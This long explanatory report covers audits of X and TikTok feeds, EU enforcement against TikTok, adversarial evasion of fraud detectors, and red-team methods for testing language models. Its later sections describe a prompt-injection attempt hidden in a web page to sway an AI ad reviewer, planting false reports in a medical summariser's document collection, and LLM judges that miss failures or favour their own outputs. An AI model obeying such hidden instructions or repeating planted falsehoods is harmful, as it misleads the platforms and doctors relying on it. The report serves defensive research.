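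In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason for the mismatch. They asked 715 US users in autumn 2024 how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition and caring for others, then used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Users' own values correlated positively with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30, where 1 would be perfect agreement), but slightly negatively with those X's ranking favoured (−0.15). The second correlation was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

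The posts people liked and reposted fitted their values well, but the posts they replied to did not, perhaps because people reply to argue. X's 2023 code weighted replies far more heavily than likes, so a few arguments could have strongly influenced the ranking. This explanation is plausible but thinly supported, since only about 65 of the 961 reactions the researchers could analyse (6.8%) were replies. Epstein and colleagues say it still needs a causal test.

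### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the longest of these experiments, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned active US users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

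| Change in percentage points, compared with people who kept their old feed | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

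The effects of switching the algorithm on were all statistically significant, but switching it off had no statistically significant effects. Neither change affected which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

The algorithmic feed contained more conservative posts than the chronological feed (17.1% against 14.6%), more posts from political activists (27.3% against 21.5%) and far fewer from news outlets (11.3% against 26.7%). Showing users more activism and less news is not quite the same as showing them extreme content.

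The researchers think the effects differ because people who saw conservative activists in the algorithmic feed started following them and continued to do so afterwards. Among people who had switched the algorithm on, even the chronological feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. These lasting follows could also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found that switching to a chronological feed had no political effect. The finding weakens any argument that treats follows and subscriptions purely as a sign of what users want.

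The comparison between the two columns is less reliable than either column alone. The researchers assigned people to feeds at random, but people had already chosen their original feed, and those who had picked the chronological one may have reacted differently for other reasons. The "switched on" results also come from only about 1,200 people. X has since rewritten much of its ranking code, so the results may not apply to the feed people see in late 2026.

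### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Re-ranking has the best experimental support of any remedy. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, built a browser extension that reordered X's feed as people used it. A language model scored political posts for eight signs of antidemocratic attitudes or hostility between parties, such as support for political violence, and flagged posts that showed at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

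The experiment ran for ten days in summer 2024 with 1,256 US users. After three days without changes, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Participants rated how warmly they felt toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. With fewer hostile posts, ratings rose by 2.1 points compared with a control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). With more hostile posts, they fell by 2.5 (0.2 to 4.8).

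Piccardi and colleagues calculate that each shift after a week of re-ranking equals about three years of change in American attitudes. However, the intervals include effects close to zero, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. People also felt about 5 points less angry while using the calmer feed, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey.

The calmer feed's effect on engagement is uncertain. The researchers found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, and conclude that any effect is probably small. However, people with the calmer feed reposted 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group (a relative drop of 38%), and liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96% (a relative drop of 16%). These differences may be due to chance, but a company that earns its money from engagement would want a larger trial before concluding that the change wouldn't reduce its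 revenue.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by users' stated preferences. They selected the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly twenty that person had rated. This simulated feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one.

The feed also became more one-sided. Nearly all of the reduction came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People may sincerely want a feed in which only their opponents get insulted. Breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones sharply reduced hostility without making the feed more one-sided.

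Nobody used this feed, so its effect on engagement is unknown. It would probably lower engagement somewhat, because in Twitter's own experiments, cited by Milli and colleagues, people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking than with the chronological one. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Switching it off lowered engagement by a statistically insignificant 0.06.

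### How quickly TikTok personalises a feed

TikTok's "For You" feed depends more on how long people watch than on whom they follow. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) audited the mobile app with sock puppets, fake accounts that simulated an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. Each account watched 25 videos from a search on its topic, then scrolled through 200 videos in the feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest.

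| Topic | Share of feed, interested account | Share of feed, account that skipped everything |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% |
| Fitness | 38.0% | 1.5% |

To test how well people can undo this, the researchers copied an account's viewing history onto new accounts and had those accounts behave differently. In a test with cooking, the topic appeared in 30.5% of the next videos for accounts that kept watching, 16% for accounts that skipped cooking videos, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure is about the same as for an account with no history. But TikTok places the "Not Interested" button in the share menu or behind a long press, where many users may never find it.

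The effect often wore off once an account began watching the topic again. After 200 videos of skipping, accounts that went back to watching received significantly more of the topic than accounts that kept skipping. This happened in all five cooking runs, four of five fitness runs and two of five betting runs. This "relapse", as the researchers called it, was less common after accounts had used the button.

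Most people would want this for cooking, since someone who watches recipes again has probably regained an interest in them. But for a person trying to stop gambling, a moment of weakness can bring the gambling clips back. The audit measured how much of a topic appeared, not how extreme it was, so it shows that the feed narrowed but not whether the content became more extreme.

### Younger users

Researchers can register a sock puppet (a scripted account) as a child to test for harm without exposing real children. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) summarises an audit by Eltaher and colleagues of TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. Accounts registered as 13-year-olds encountered harmful content more often and sooner than accounts registered with older ages. Age protections should have the opposite effect, though scripted accounts can't show how many real 13-year-olds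 have the same experience.

EU law bans advertisements that target minors by profiling them. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) reports that TikTok accounts posing as minors saw less commercial content, but that influencers' promotions, including undisclosed ones, closely matched the interests TikTok had inferred. These promotions fall outside the law's definition of an advertisement, so a platform could pass a test of its formal advertisements while targeting children with other commercial content.

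### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the risks that arise from their design, including their recommender systems (Article 34), and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks (Article 35).

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the law through the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). The finding covers both articles because the Commission thinks TikTok neither assessed the risk adequately nor did enough to reduce it (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments, but investigators found that it had not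 analysed them properly (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). Officials described the case as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

The Commission uses "rabbit hole" differently from most of the YouTube researchers. Liu and colleagues use the term only for content that becomes more extreme, while the Commission objects to repeated exposure to similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image, even if no single video is extreme. Evidence that YouTube's recommendations do not escalate is therefore no defence for TikTok, but Kaplan and colleagues' results on how quickly a feed fills with one topic are directly relevant. A red team would therefore need to measure the whole sequence a user sees, because a moderator who checked each video separately might find nothing to remove.

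The finding is not final, and TikTok can examine the evidence and respond. It follows preliminary findings in February about addictive features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and in July about the protection of minors. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). The maximum fine is 6% of the global turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, or about $11 billion if ByteDance reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped to earn in 2025. In *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie counts five preliminary findings against TikTok so far and complains that none has had far-reaching consequences.

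The DSA also requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed not based on profiling. Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest that this option may do little for people who already follow accounts an algorithm showed them.

Article 40 requires these platforms to give vetted researchers the data they need to study systemic risks in the EU. Most of the studies above relied on browser extensions, automated accounts or volunteers, which show what a feed displayed but not the candidate posts it left out or the score each post received. With the platforms' internal data, researchers could test whether a change in ranking caused a change in what people saw, without guessing when the platform had altered its code.

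## How does repeated probing reveal what a fraud detector misses?

A fraudster who keeps trying payments and notes which ones get through may find a kind of payment that the detector wrongly accepts, much as researchers audit a recommendation feed with test accounts. Laboratory attacks on fraud detectors have succeeded between about 25% and 100% of the time. The rate depends heavily on what the attacker can see and change, and most studies let the attacker see and change more than an ordinary fraudster could.

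### From a payment to a decision

When someone makes a payment, the detector turns it into a list of numbers called features. Some describe the payment itself, such as the amount and the time. Others summarise the customer's history, such as how many payments they have made in the past day or whether they have paid this recipient before. A model trained on earlier payments combines the features into a score. If the score is above a threshold, the bank refuses the payment or sends it to an analyst.

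The bank can keep the fraud score secret, but it has to tell customers whether their payments went through. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) describes a way to attack models of this general kind using only their decisions.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1,000, the detector refuses everything above a secret cut-off, and an outsider can submit a payment with any score they like. They start at 500. If the detector accepts, the cut-off is between 500 and 1,000, so they try 750 next. Each answer halves the range, so after *n* answers it is 1,000/2ⁿ units wide. That is about 31 units after five answers and about one unit after ten.

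Real detectors are harder to probe. A fraudster can't see the score or choose it directly, and the same payment may score differently on another card with another history. They may also lose the card after a refusal. Ten attempts is therefore a best case for the attacker, but it shows how much they can learn from a plain yes or no.

### Three hundred frauds in a million payments

Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent. The detector catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 4,995 honest payments. Then fraudsters discover a pattern that gets 300 of those 900 past the detector.

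| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 900 | 600 |
| Share of fraud caught | 90% | 60% |
| Honest payments flagged | 4,995 | 4,995 |
| Share of flagged payments that are fraudulent | 15.3% | 10.7% |
| Accuracy | 99.49% | 99.46% |

The number of missed frauds has quadrupled, from 100 to 400, while accuracy has fallen by 0.03 percentage points. A detector that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate, which is higher than the accuracy before or after this increase.

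The analysts who review flagged payments may be misled even more. They now find 600 frauds instead of 900, so fraud seems to have fallen. The bank may not find out otherwise until customers dispute the charges, perhaps weeks later.

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, produced a similar effect using 284,807 real card payments from 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. Their detector caught 92% of the frauds in the test data and flagged about five honest payments for each fraud it caught. The researchers, who had full access to the model, then altered the frauds it had caught. The share of test frauds caught fell to 56%, but accuracy stayed at 0.99. Of the 36 altered frauds that fooled this detector, 34 also fooled a second detector of a different type.

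A fraudster could not have carried out this attack as described. To protect customers' privacy, the dataset replaces most of the original features with 28 abstract combinations of them. In the example Fok and colleagues print, the attack changed all 28 but lowered the amount only from 19.73 to 17.53. Nobody knows what a person at a checkout would have to do to produce those changes, or whether it is possible.

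### What spam filters taught researchers

Much of the early research on attackers who adapt to a detector was about spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated filtering as a game between the filter's owner and the spammer. The owner loses something with each mistake, while the spammer loses something with each change to a message and gains if the message gets through.

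A test of the idea used 2,893 messages from a linguistics mailing list, including 481 spam messages. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481. When simulated spammers could add up to 20 innocent-looking words to each message, the same filter missed all 481. A filter designed to account for this trick missed only 93 and blocked no legitimate mail.

That recovery is a best case, because the improved filter knew exactly what changes the spammers could make and how much each would reduce their payoff, while the spammers assumed they still faced the old filter. When the researchers let both sides keep adapting, their strategies never stabilised. Words that had helped spam get through in one round became signs of spam in the next. The spammers then stopped using those words, so they no longer indicated spam.

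A real spammer does not know the filter's internal settings and has to experiment. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied an attacker who sends messages to a test account to see which ones the filter blocks. The attacker starts with one blocked message and one accepted message. They only need to find a small change that gets their own message through, which they can do without reconstructing the whole filter.

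Lowd and Meek trained two spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Using a list of 1,000 common words, a simulated attacker needed a median of about 10,000 queries against one filter and 25,000 against the other. Disguising a message took a median of 12 word changes for the first filter and 34 for the second. In 16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other, the attack could not start because the attacker never found a first word that changed the verdict.

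A spammer can send 10,000 test messages for almost nothing, but a card thief would run out of cards before testing that many transactions. Lowd and Meek point out that they did not design their method to save queries, and that an attacker who knew the field could use far fewer. They left open whether what an attacker learns would still be useful after the owner retrains the filter.

### Practising on a copy

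An attacker can avoid using up attempts on the real detector by practising on a substitute. Carminati, Santini and colleagues tested this in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), using about a million real transactions from one bank. The records contained no known fraud, so the researchers added synthetic frauds designed with banking experts.

In the basic version, the simulated attacker knew nothing about the bank's detector but had an older set of transactions, which they used to train their own detector. They attempted a fraud only if their detector classified it as legitimate. They could choose the amount and time of each payment, and they had a month of the victim's transaction history. In practice, this would require infecting the victim's device with malware or stealing their login details.

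The evasion rate is the share of frauds actually carried out that the bank's detector accepted. The researchers also counted how often the detector caught the attack on a victim as a whole. The table compares an attacker who tried to make 20 payments of €2,500 from each victim's account with one who tried to make five of €15,000.

| Bank's detector | Frauds missed in ordinary testing | Evasion rate, 20 payments | Attacks detected, 20 payments | Attacks detected, 5 payments |
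|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 63% | 93% | 68% |
| Active learning | 10.3% | 54% | 100% | 36% |
| XGBoost | 6.4% | 80% | 69% | 26% |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 85% | 44% | 22% |
| Logistic regression | 53.8% | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| Banksealer | 88.5% | 95% | 6% | 26% |

The random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, accepted 63% of the individual frauds but detected the attack on 93% of victims. The two measures differ because an attacker who makes many payments from one account has many chances to be caught.

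Banksealer, which the bank was using at the time, was 98.4% accurate in ordinary testing but missed 88.5% of the synthetic frauds. The attack's 95% evasion rate against Banksealer is therefore weak evidence of the attack's strength, because most frauds would have got through anyway. The comparison with the other detectors is a little unfair to Banksealer, since the researchers tuned the others but kept the bank's own settings for Banksealer.

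Carminati and colleagues also gave the attacker more information. Knowing which features the detector used, or having the bank's training data, made surprisingly little difference. The paper's summary gives evasion rates of 60% to 100%, but the full results go as low as 45%, for an attacker with the training data. With a complete copy of the detector, the attacker evaded it every time by dropping every payment that the copy flagged.

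All these rates leave out the frauds that the attacker abandoned. In the basic version, the attacker's own detector rejected 30% to 50% of the planned payments. The researchers add that banks guard their transaction data closely, so even the basic attack would be hard to carry out.

### What a fraudster can learn in 4,000 attempts

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) simulates a fraudster who has no practice data and no access to customers' histories. A reinforcement learning program submits a fraudulent payment, receives a reward if the detector accepts it, and uses the result to adjust the next payment.

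One experiment used simulated payments and two detectors, a random forest and a neural network, that performed about equally well in ordinary testing. Both were 89% accurate, and the random forest caught 82% of frauds while the neural network caught 81%. The table shows the average success rate over the first 300, 1,000 and 4,000 attempts.

| Detector and what the attacker could control | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
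|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, all features | 15% | 37% | 75% |
| Random forest, history features hidden | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Neural network, all features | 72% | 86% | 89% |
| Neural network, history features hidden | 80% | 93% | 97% |

At first the attacker did no better than an ordinary fraudster, whose frauds got past the random forest 18% of the time. With control of every feature, the attacker succeeded in about 88% of the last 3,000 attempts. The attacker learned almost nothing in 4,000 attempts when the detector also used features that summarised the customer's and the shop's history, which the attacker could neither see nor set. But hiding the same features did nothing to protect the neural network, which may have relied more on the features the attacker could still set.

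In this simulation, a refusal also blocks the card. A success rate of 75% over 4,000 attempts therefore means about 1,000 blocked cards, 255 of them in the first 300 attempts. Lunghi and colleagues argue that a fraudster has to make money while learning, because the supply of cards is limited and the bank may update its model at any time.

The simulation also gives the attacker an immediate and final answer. A real bank may accept a payment, then block the card the next day after an analyst reviews the payment. By then the fraudster may have made more payments of the same kind, believing that they worked. The simulation leaves out features with fixed categories, such as the type of card, and limits on how often a card can be used. For these reasons, the researchers say their attack is not an immediate threat to any real system.

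### Features that a fraudster can't change

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the results depend on such restrictions. One of its four datasets covers loans, and the task is to predict which borrowers will default. The monthly instalment follows from the amount, the interest rate and the length of the loan. An attack that changes one of these numbers without the others produces an impossible record, which a bank's software could reject before it reaches the model.

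A simple way to test a model is to let the attack change anything and discard the impossible records afterwards. On the loan data, this left an average of 3.7 valid records that changed the model's verdict, in a test set of about 26,800, so the model looked almost perfectly safe. The researchers then made the attack correct the instalment after every step and change only what a borrower could influence. Against the same model, with the same limit on the size of each change, the attack produced 2,832 valid records that changed the verdict. That count includes every changed verdict, so some of the records may be good loans that the model wrongly marked as risky.

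The opposite happened with online payments. An attack that kept the categories valid changed 93.7 verdicts on average, but only 4.3 when limited to features that a payer could plausibly control. The attacker could change few of the model's most useful features.

*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) also found that a few features matter most, in this case for detecting fake websites. The detectors scored between 0.979 and 0.995 on a measure where 1 is perfect. But the median effort needed to evade them was only 2, on a scale where the easiest single change counted as 1, and most successful evasions used the same few features.

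A bank could therefore make its detector more robust by relying on features that a fraudster can't set, such as the age of an account. But the bank may be wrong about which features those are. Someone who takes over a ten-year-old account also gets its ten years of good behaviour. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) lists "warm-up fraud" among the established patterns in card payments. As the name suggests, a fraudster can behave honestly for a while to build up a good record.

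### Card testing and automated payments

In card testing, criminals make small payments with stolen card numbers to find out which cards still work. They keep the amounts small because the cardholder may not notice the charge. They mainly want to learn about the cards, but they may also learn from the results what sort of payment the detector accepts.

Each small payment made to test a stolen card looks harmless, and refusing one would save the bank almost nothing. The pattern is easier to see across all of a shop's payments, where many different cards are used for similar small amounts and an unusual number of payments fail. A detector that checks one card at a time could miss this pattern. A red team that measures success by the money stolen could miss it too, because the loss comes later, when someone uses the cards that worked.

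Automation could make probing faster. *Agentic Commerce Bench* examines AI agents that spend money on a user's behalf, and argues that they face old fraud patterns that automated sellers can now use at machine speed. The paper also tests garak, a scanner that looks for weaknesses in language models. It found the supplied jailbreak (an input that gets a model past its safety rules) but missed payment evasion, which it was never designed to detect. A company that tests its payment agent only with tools for chatbots could miss this kind of fraud.

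### Hidden text for an automated reviewer

Some detectors read text as well as numbers. For example, advertising platforms can use language models to check ads and the pages they link to. In March 2026, Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported what it called its first observed case of someone trying to evade an AI ad reviewer. The attacker hid instructions to the reviewer in a web page, a technique called prompt injection.

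This is the company's own observation, and one case shows that somebody has tried the method, not that it is common or works well. But this form of evasion could need very little probing, because someone who hides an instruction asks for the verdict directly, while an ordinary fraudster has to discover which features affect the verdict. If the platform rejects the advertisement, they still gain some information, and they can reword the instruction and submit the advertisement again.

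Banks could face the same problem. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes systems in which a language model gathers evidence about a suspicious case before it decides. If that evidence includes text the suspect wrote, such as a payment reference or a message to customer service, a hidden instruction could reach the model.

### Limiting attempts and linking them

The simplest defence against probing is to limit the number of attempts. With a limit of five, the outsider in the example would know the cut-off only to within 31 units, instead of one. But they would usually have found a score that the detector accepts, no more than 31 units below the cut-off, so the limit helps less than it seems to. Limits better protect detectors with many features, where an attacker may need thousands of answers. They are no use against someone who practises on a copy, as in Carminati and colleagues'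 study.

A limit on each account also fails if the fraudster has several accounts, since two accounts with five attempts each provide ten answers. The bank therefore has to link the attempts, for example by a shared device or recipient. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (2026) borrows this idea from payment systems to protect AI agents. Its detector uses sequences, speed and earlier attempts instead of judging each input separately.

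Carminati and colleagues' results suggest linking can work well. The random forest accepted most of the fraudulent payments but still detected most of the attacks, because each victim's payments belonged to one account. Fraudsters can respond by making fewer payments from each account. With five payments per victim instead of 20, the detection rate fell from 93% to 68%, although the payments were also larger. Linking can also hurt honest people, since a family may share a computer and hundreds of students may share a university's network.

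### Making the answers less reliable

A bank could also add some randomness to its decisions, for example by picking a new cut-off between 480 and 520 for every payment. A fraudster would then learn very little from a single answer near 500. But they don't need the exact cut-off, because every payment that scores below 480 still gets through, and they could find roughly where that safe area begins by trying repeatedly. A wider range would hide more, but the bank would accept more obvious frauds and refuse more honest payments. The bank would also struggle to explain to a customer why it accepted a payment on Monday and refused an identical one on Tuesday.

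Retraining can make a fraudster's knowledge of a detector out of date, but fraudsters can also exploit it. In a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Ventura studies fraudsters who use a form of data poisoning to take advantage of banks' regular updates. If the bank mistakes a fraud for an honest payment, that payment can enter the next set of training data and make the detector more likely to accept similar ones.

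*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) questions whether this could work, because even many fraudsters acting together would struggle to add enough payments to influence a system that handles a massive number every day. Both views could be right for different detectors. A few frauds are negligible among millions of payments, but they could noticeably change one customer's profile. The more active customers in Carminati and colleagues' data made a median of 11 transactions a month.

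### Training against the attack

Another defence is adversarial training, in which developers add attacked examples to the training data. Zeng and colleagues compared it with two alternatives by scoring how well each model ranked risky records above safe ones, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Neural network or alternative, under a realistic attack | Loans | Online payments |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.105 | 0.412 |
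| Adversarial training | 0.316 | 0.453 |
| Limiting extreme values | 0.105 | 0.367 |
| Three models combined | 0.108 | 0.030 |

Without an attack, the undefended network scored 0.308 on loans and 0.433 on online payments, so adversarial training restored all of the lost performance. However, the training examples came from the same method used in the attack. As with the improved spam filter, the result shows how well the defence works when the defender has guessed the attack correctly.

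Combining three models did badly on both datasets, although fooling all three at once might seem harder than fooling one. Fok and colleagues found that frauds altered to fool one model usually fooled another trained on the same data, which may partly explain the poor performance.

### Analysts and honest customers

Human analysts can spot fraud that a model misses, but they see only a small share of payments. Carminati and colleagues assumed that a bank could inspect about 1% of transactions. If analysts inspect only the transactions with the highest scores, they never see a fraud whose score the attacker has managed to lower. Lunghi and colleagues point out that such a fraud doesn't have to look natural to a person, because no person is likely to look at it.

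The bank could have its analysts spend some of their time reviewing payments that the detector accepted. In the example of a million payments, the 400 missed frauds are among 994,405 accepted payments. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about four missed frauds, compared with about one before the attack. Reviewing that many payments is a lot of work for weak evidence, though analysts could improve their chances of finding fraud by concentrating on small payments or new recipients.

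The bank could also lower its threshold and flag more payments, which would affect mostly honest customers. The detector in the example already flags more than five honest payments for every fraud it catches. Some of those customers may be buying medicine or paying for a hotel room abroad, and a refusal could harm them.

Suppose that catching the 300 lost frauds again would double the number of honest payments flagged, from 4,995 to 9,990. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the frauds cost and how quickly the bank can clear an honest payment. But accuracy would fall from 99.46% to 98.99%, about 16 times the drop caused by the attack, so a fraud team judged on accuracy would have a good reason to leave those frauds uncaught.

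## How can a red team detect a small, targeted change in behaviour?

A red team can detect a small, targeted change by running a paired test with enough cases about the target and counting the answers that change. The team also has to check its grader, because an LLM judge can produce more false alarms than there are real failures.

A random sample of cases could miss the target. If 50 of 10,000 questions concern one drug, as in the earlier example, a sample of 300 has about a 22% chance of including none of them.

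### Naming the harm

The team should start with a harm specific enough to check and a person who could cause it. In the example of the invented trial report that calls a drug safe in pregnancy, the harm is that a doctor using a hospital's summariser reads that the drug is safe for a pregnant patient when it isn't. Anyone who can get a document into the summariser's collection could cause this.

Clinicians can think of harms that engineers would miss. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 workshop with 46 participants, 18 of whom had a clinical background. In each group, a clinician explained their daily work, and the group then tried requests that a well-meaning user might make during that work. In about two hours, the 12 groups found 32 prompts that led to potentially harmful answers.

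One group gave GPT-4o the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labelled "before" and "after" surgery, and its output described the spine as much straighter after surgery. Another group asked Llama 3 70B which of two patients should get a liver transplant first, but gave a severity score for only one. The model's answer treated the missing score as lower.

The workshop can't show how common such answers are, because participants reported only failures. A paired test can measure a harm from a list like this.

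### Building the pairs

What the team keeps the same and what it changes depend on the system.

| | Medical summariser | Recommendation feed | Fraud detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | Question, model and other documents | Viewing history so far | The fraud and the account |
| What differs | One false trial report | What the account watches next | Details that a fraudster could change |
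| What the team counts | Answers that call the drug safe | Betting clips in the next 200 videos | Payments that the detector accepts |

If the hospital updates its model between the two runs, the team can't tell which change altered the answers.

The team should also record whether the search component retrieved the false report. Suppose it does so for 40% of the questions, and the model follows the report in half of those cases. The doctor then gets a bad answer to 20% of the questions. If the team instead gave the report directly to the model for every question, it would measure a rate of 50%.

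The questions should vary in wording, stage of pregnancy and the patient's other illnesses, as real ones do. A few questions about similar drugs would show whether the effect extends to them. The team should plant the report in a private copy of the collection, because fake research can spread, as the bixonimania papers did.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

The team should define "unsafe" before anyone reads the answers. Here, an answer might count as unsafe if it recommends the drug to a pregnant patient or calls it safe for her, even if it also mentions conflicting evidence.

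The team also has to decide whether to report attack success or accuracy, which can differ noticeably. In Zhou and colleagues' test of single false sentences, the models first answered 71.1% of the questions correctly, and the false sentence overturned 51.5% of those answers. That loss of 36.6 percentage points would have reduced accuracy to 34.5%, but accuracy was 38.0% because about 3.5% of all answers went from wrong to right. This breakdown is approximate because the published figures are averages over 11 configurations.

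### Running controls

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so some answers will change even without manipulation. A red team can estimate how many by running the clean version twice on the same questions and comparing the answers.

This control matters most when a test keeps only the questions that the model got right the first time. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt. If testers ask it the questions it got right again, it will get 20% of them wrong, so they would report a 20% attack success rate even if they had added a false sentence that had no effect.

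Another control replaces the false report with an accurate one of the same length, to check that the falsehood, and not just the extra text, affects behaviour. The team can also include a blatant manipulation that almost certainly works, since failing to detect it would reveal a fault in the test.

A result could also depend on which model wrote the false text. Zhou and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to write their false sentences, then used GPT-5.4 to write new ones for 600 of the questions. The success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed, at 63.8% with Gemini 3 Flash's sentences and 63.0% with GPT-5.4's.

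### A model design with edited radiology reports

Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, ran a large paired test on models that rewrite radiology reports in plain language. They built a dictionary of 247 terms with alternatives that would change a report's meaning, such as "severe" for "mild", and a radiologist validated it. They did not use a language model to write the edits because it might add its own mistakes.

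The researchers sampled 300 CT and MRI reports and made five edited versions of each. They swapped up to one, four or sixteen terms in three of the versions and removed findings from the other two. Six models summarised the original and edited reports with each of two prompts, which gave 300 × 5 × 6 × 2 = 18,000 pairs.

In this test, a summary should preserve the report's content, including the edit. If the word "severe" appears in the edited report, it should also appear in the summary the patient reads. In Zhou and colleagues' test, by contrast, the model should resist a false sentence about a treatment.

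GPT-5-mini did best overall. With the more detailed prompt, it fully conveyed the swapped terms in 39.9% of summaries and partly conveyed them in another 42.0%. Some kinds of term were missing far more often than others.

| Kind of term swapped | Swaps missing from GPT-5-mini's summaries |
|---|---|
| Anatomy | 23.7% |
| Certainty of the diagnosis | 22.3% |
| Descriptors, such as "substantial" | 21.2% |
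| Disease or abnormality | 8.1% |

A patient would therefore usually learn the right disease, but might not learn where it was, how severe it was or how sure the radiologist was. The word "suspicious" was missing in 24 of 46 cases.

These rates may be somewhat too high. GPT-5, acting as judge, listed the differences it found between the two summaries, and software searched that list for the swapped terms. If a summary turned "substantial" into "large" and the judge wrote "large", the software could have counted the swap as missing.

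Two radiologists also rated 105 pairs. The researchers measured agreement with macro-F1, a score that averages over the possible ratings and equals 1 when two raters agree completely. The judge scored 0.55 and 0.56 against the two radiologists, who scored 0.53 against each other. Paschali and colleagues call the judge's agreement comparable to the radiologists', which is true, but the radiologists agreed little with each other. Three of the four ratings were yes-or-no questions, and two people answering these at random, with the same share of yeses, would score about 0.50. The radiologists scored only 0.46 against each other on whether a summary contained invented information.

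Agreement was better on whether a summary reflected the edit, at 0.59 to 0.61 on a three-point scale where random ratings would give about 0.33. The ratings of missing edits are therefore more trustworthy than those of invented information.

The choice of judge also affected the ranking. GPT-5 rated GPT-5-mini's summaries the most faithful, while MedGemma, used as a second judge, ranked its own summaries first. Paschali and colleagues consider this self-preference marginal, but a team comparing two models with similar scores should use a judge unrelated to either.

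### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A team can correct a judge's count of unsafe answers if it knows how often the judge is wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The formula requires the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of unsafe answers it flags, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of safe answers it flags by mistake. People estimate both by grading a sample of the same answers by hand.

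true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose a judge flags 30% of 1,000 answers and has a false-positive rate of 24% and a sensitivity of 90%. The true rate is (0.30 − 0.24) ÷ (0.90 − 0.24), or about 9%. The 24% is the lowest false-positive rate among the judges in Yu and colleagues' study of conflicting evidence; the highest was 50%.

| | Unsafe answers | Safe answers | Total |
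|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 91 | 909 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 82 | 218 | 300 |

Almost three-quarters of the flags are false alarms. The judge catches most of the unsafe answers, but it also wrongly flags some of the safe ones, and there are ten times as many of those. With these error rates, it would overstate the rate of unsafe answers whenever the true rate is below about 71%.

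If people had graded 100 safe and 100 unsafe answers to estimate the judge's error rates, Lee and colleagues' method would give the corrected figure a 95% confidence interval from zero to about 20%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from estimating the false-positive rate, so the team would do better to spend most of its grading time on safe answers.

A judge can also miss most failures. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge detected only about a fifth of the failure patterns in AI agents that handle transactions. If a judge with a sensitivity of 20% flagged 10% of answers and raised no false alarms, the true failure rate would be 50%. If it flagged nothing, the true rate could be almost anything, because without human grades nobody would know whether the judge could detect the failure.

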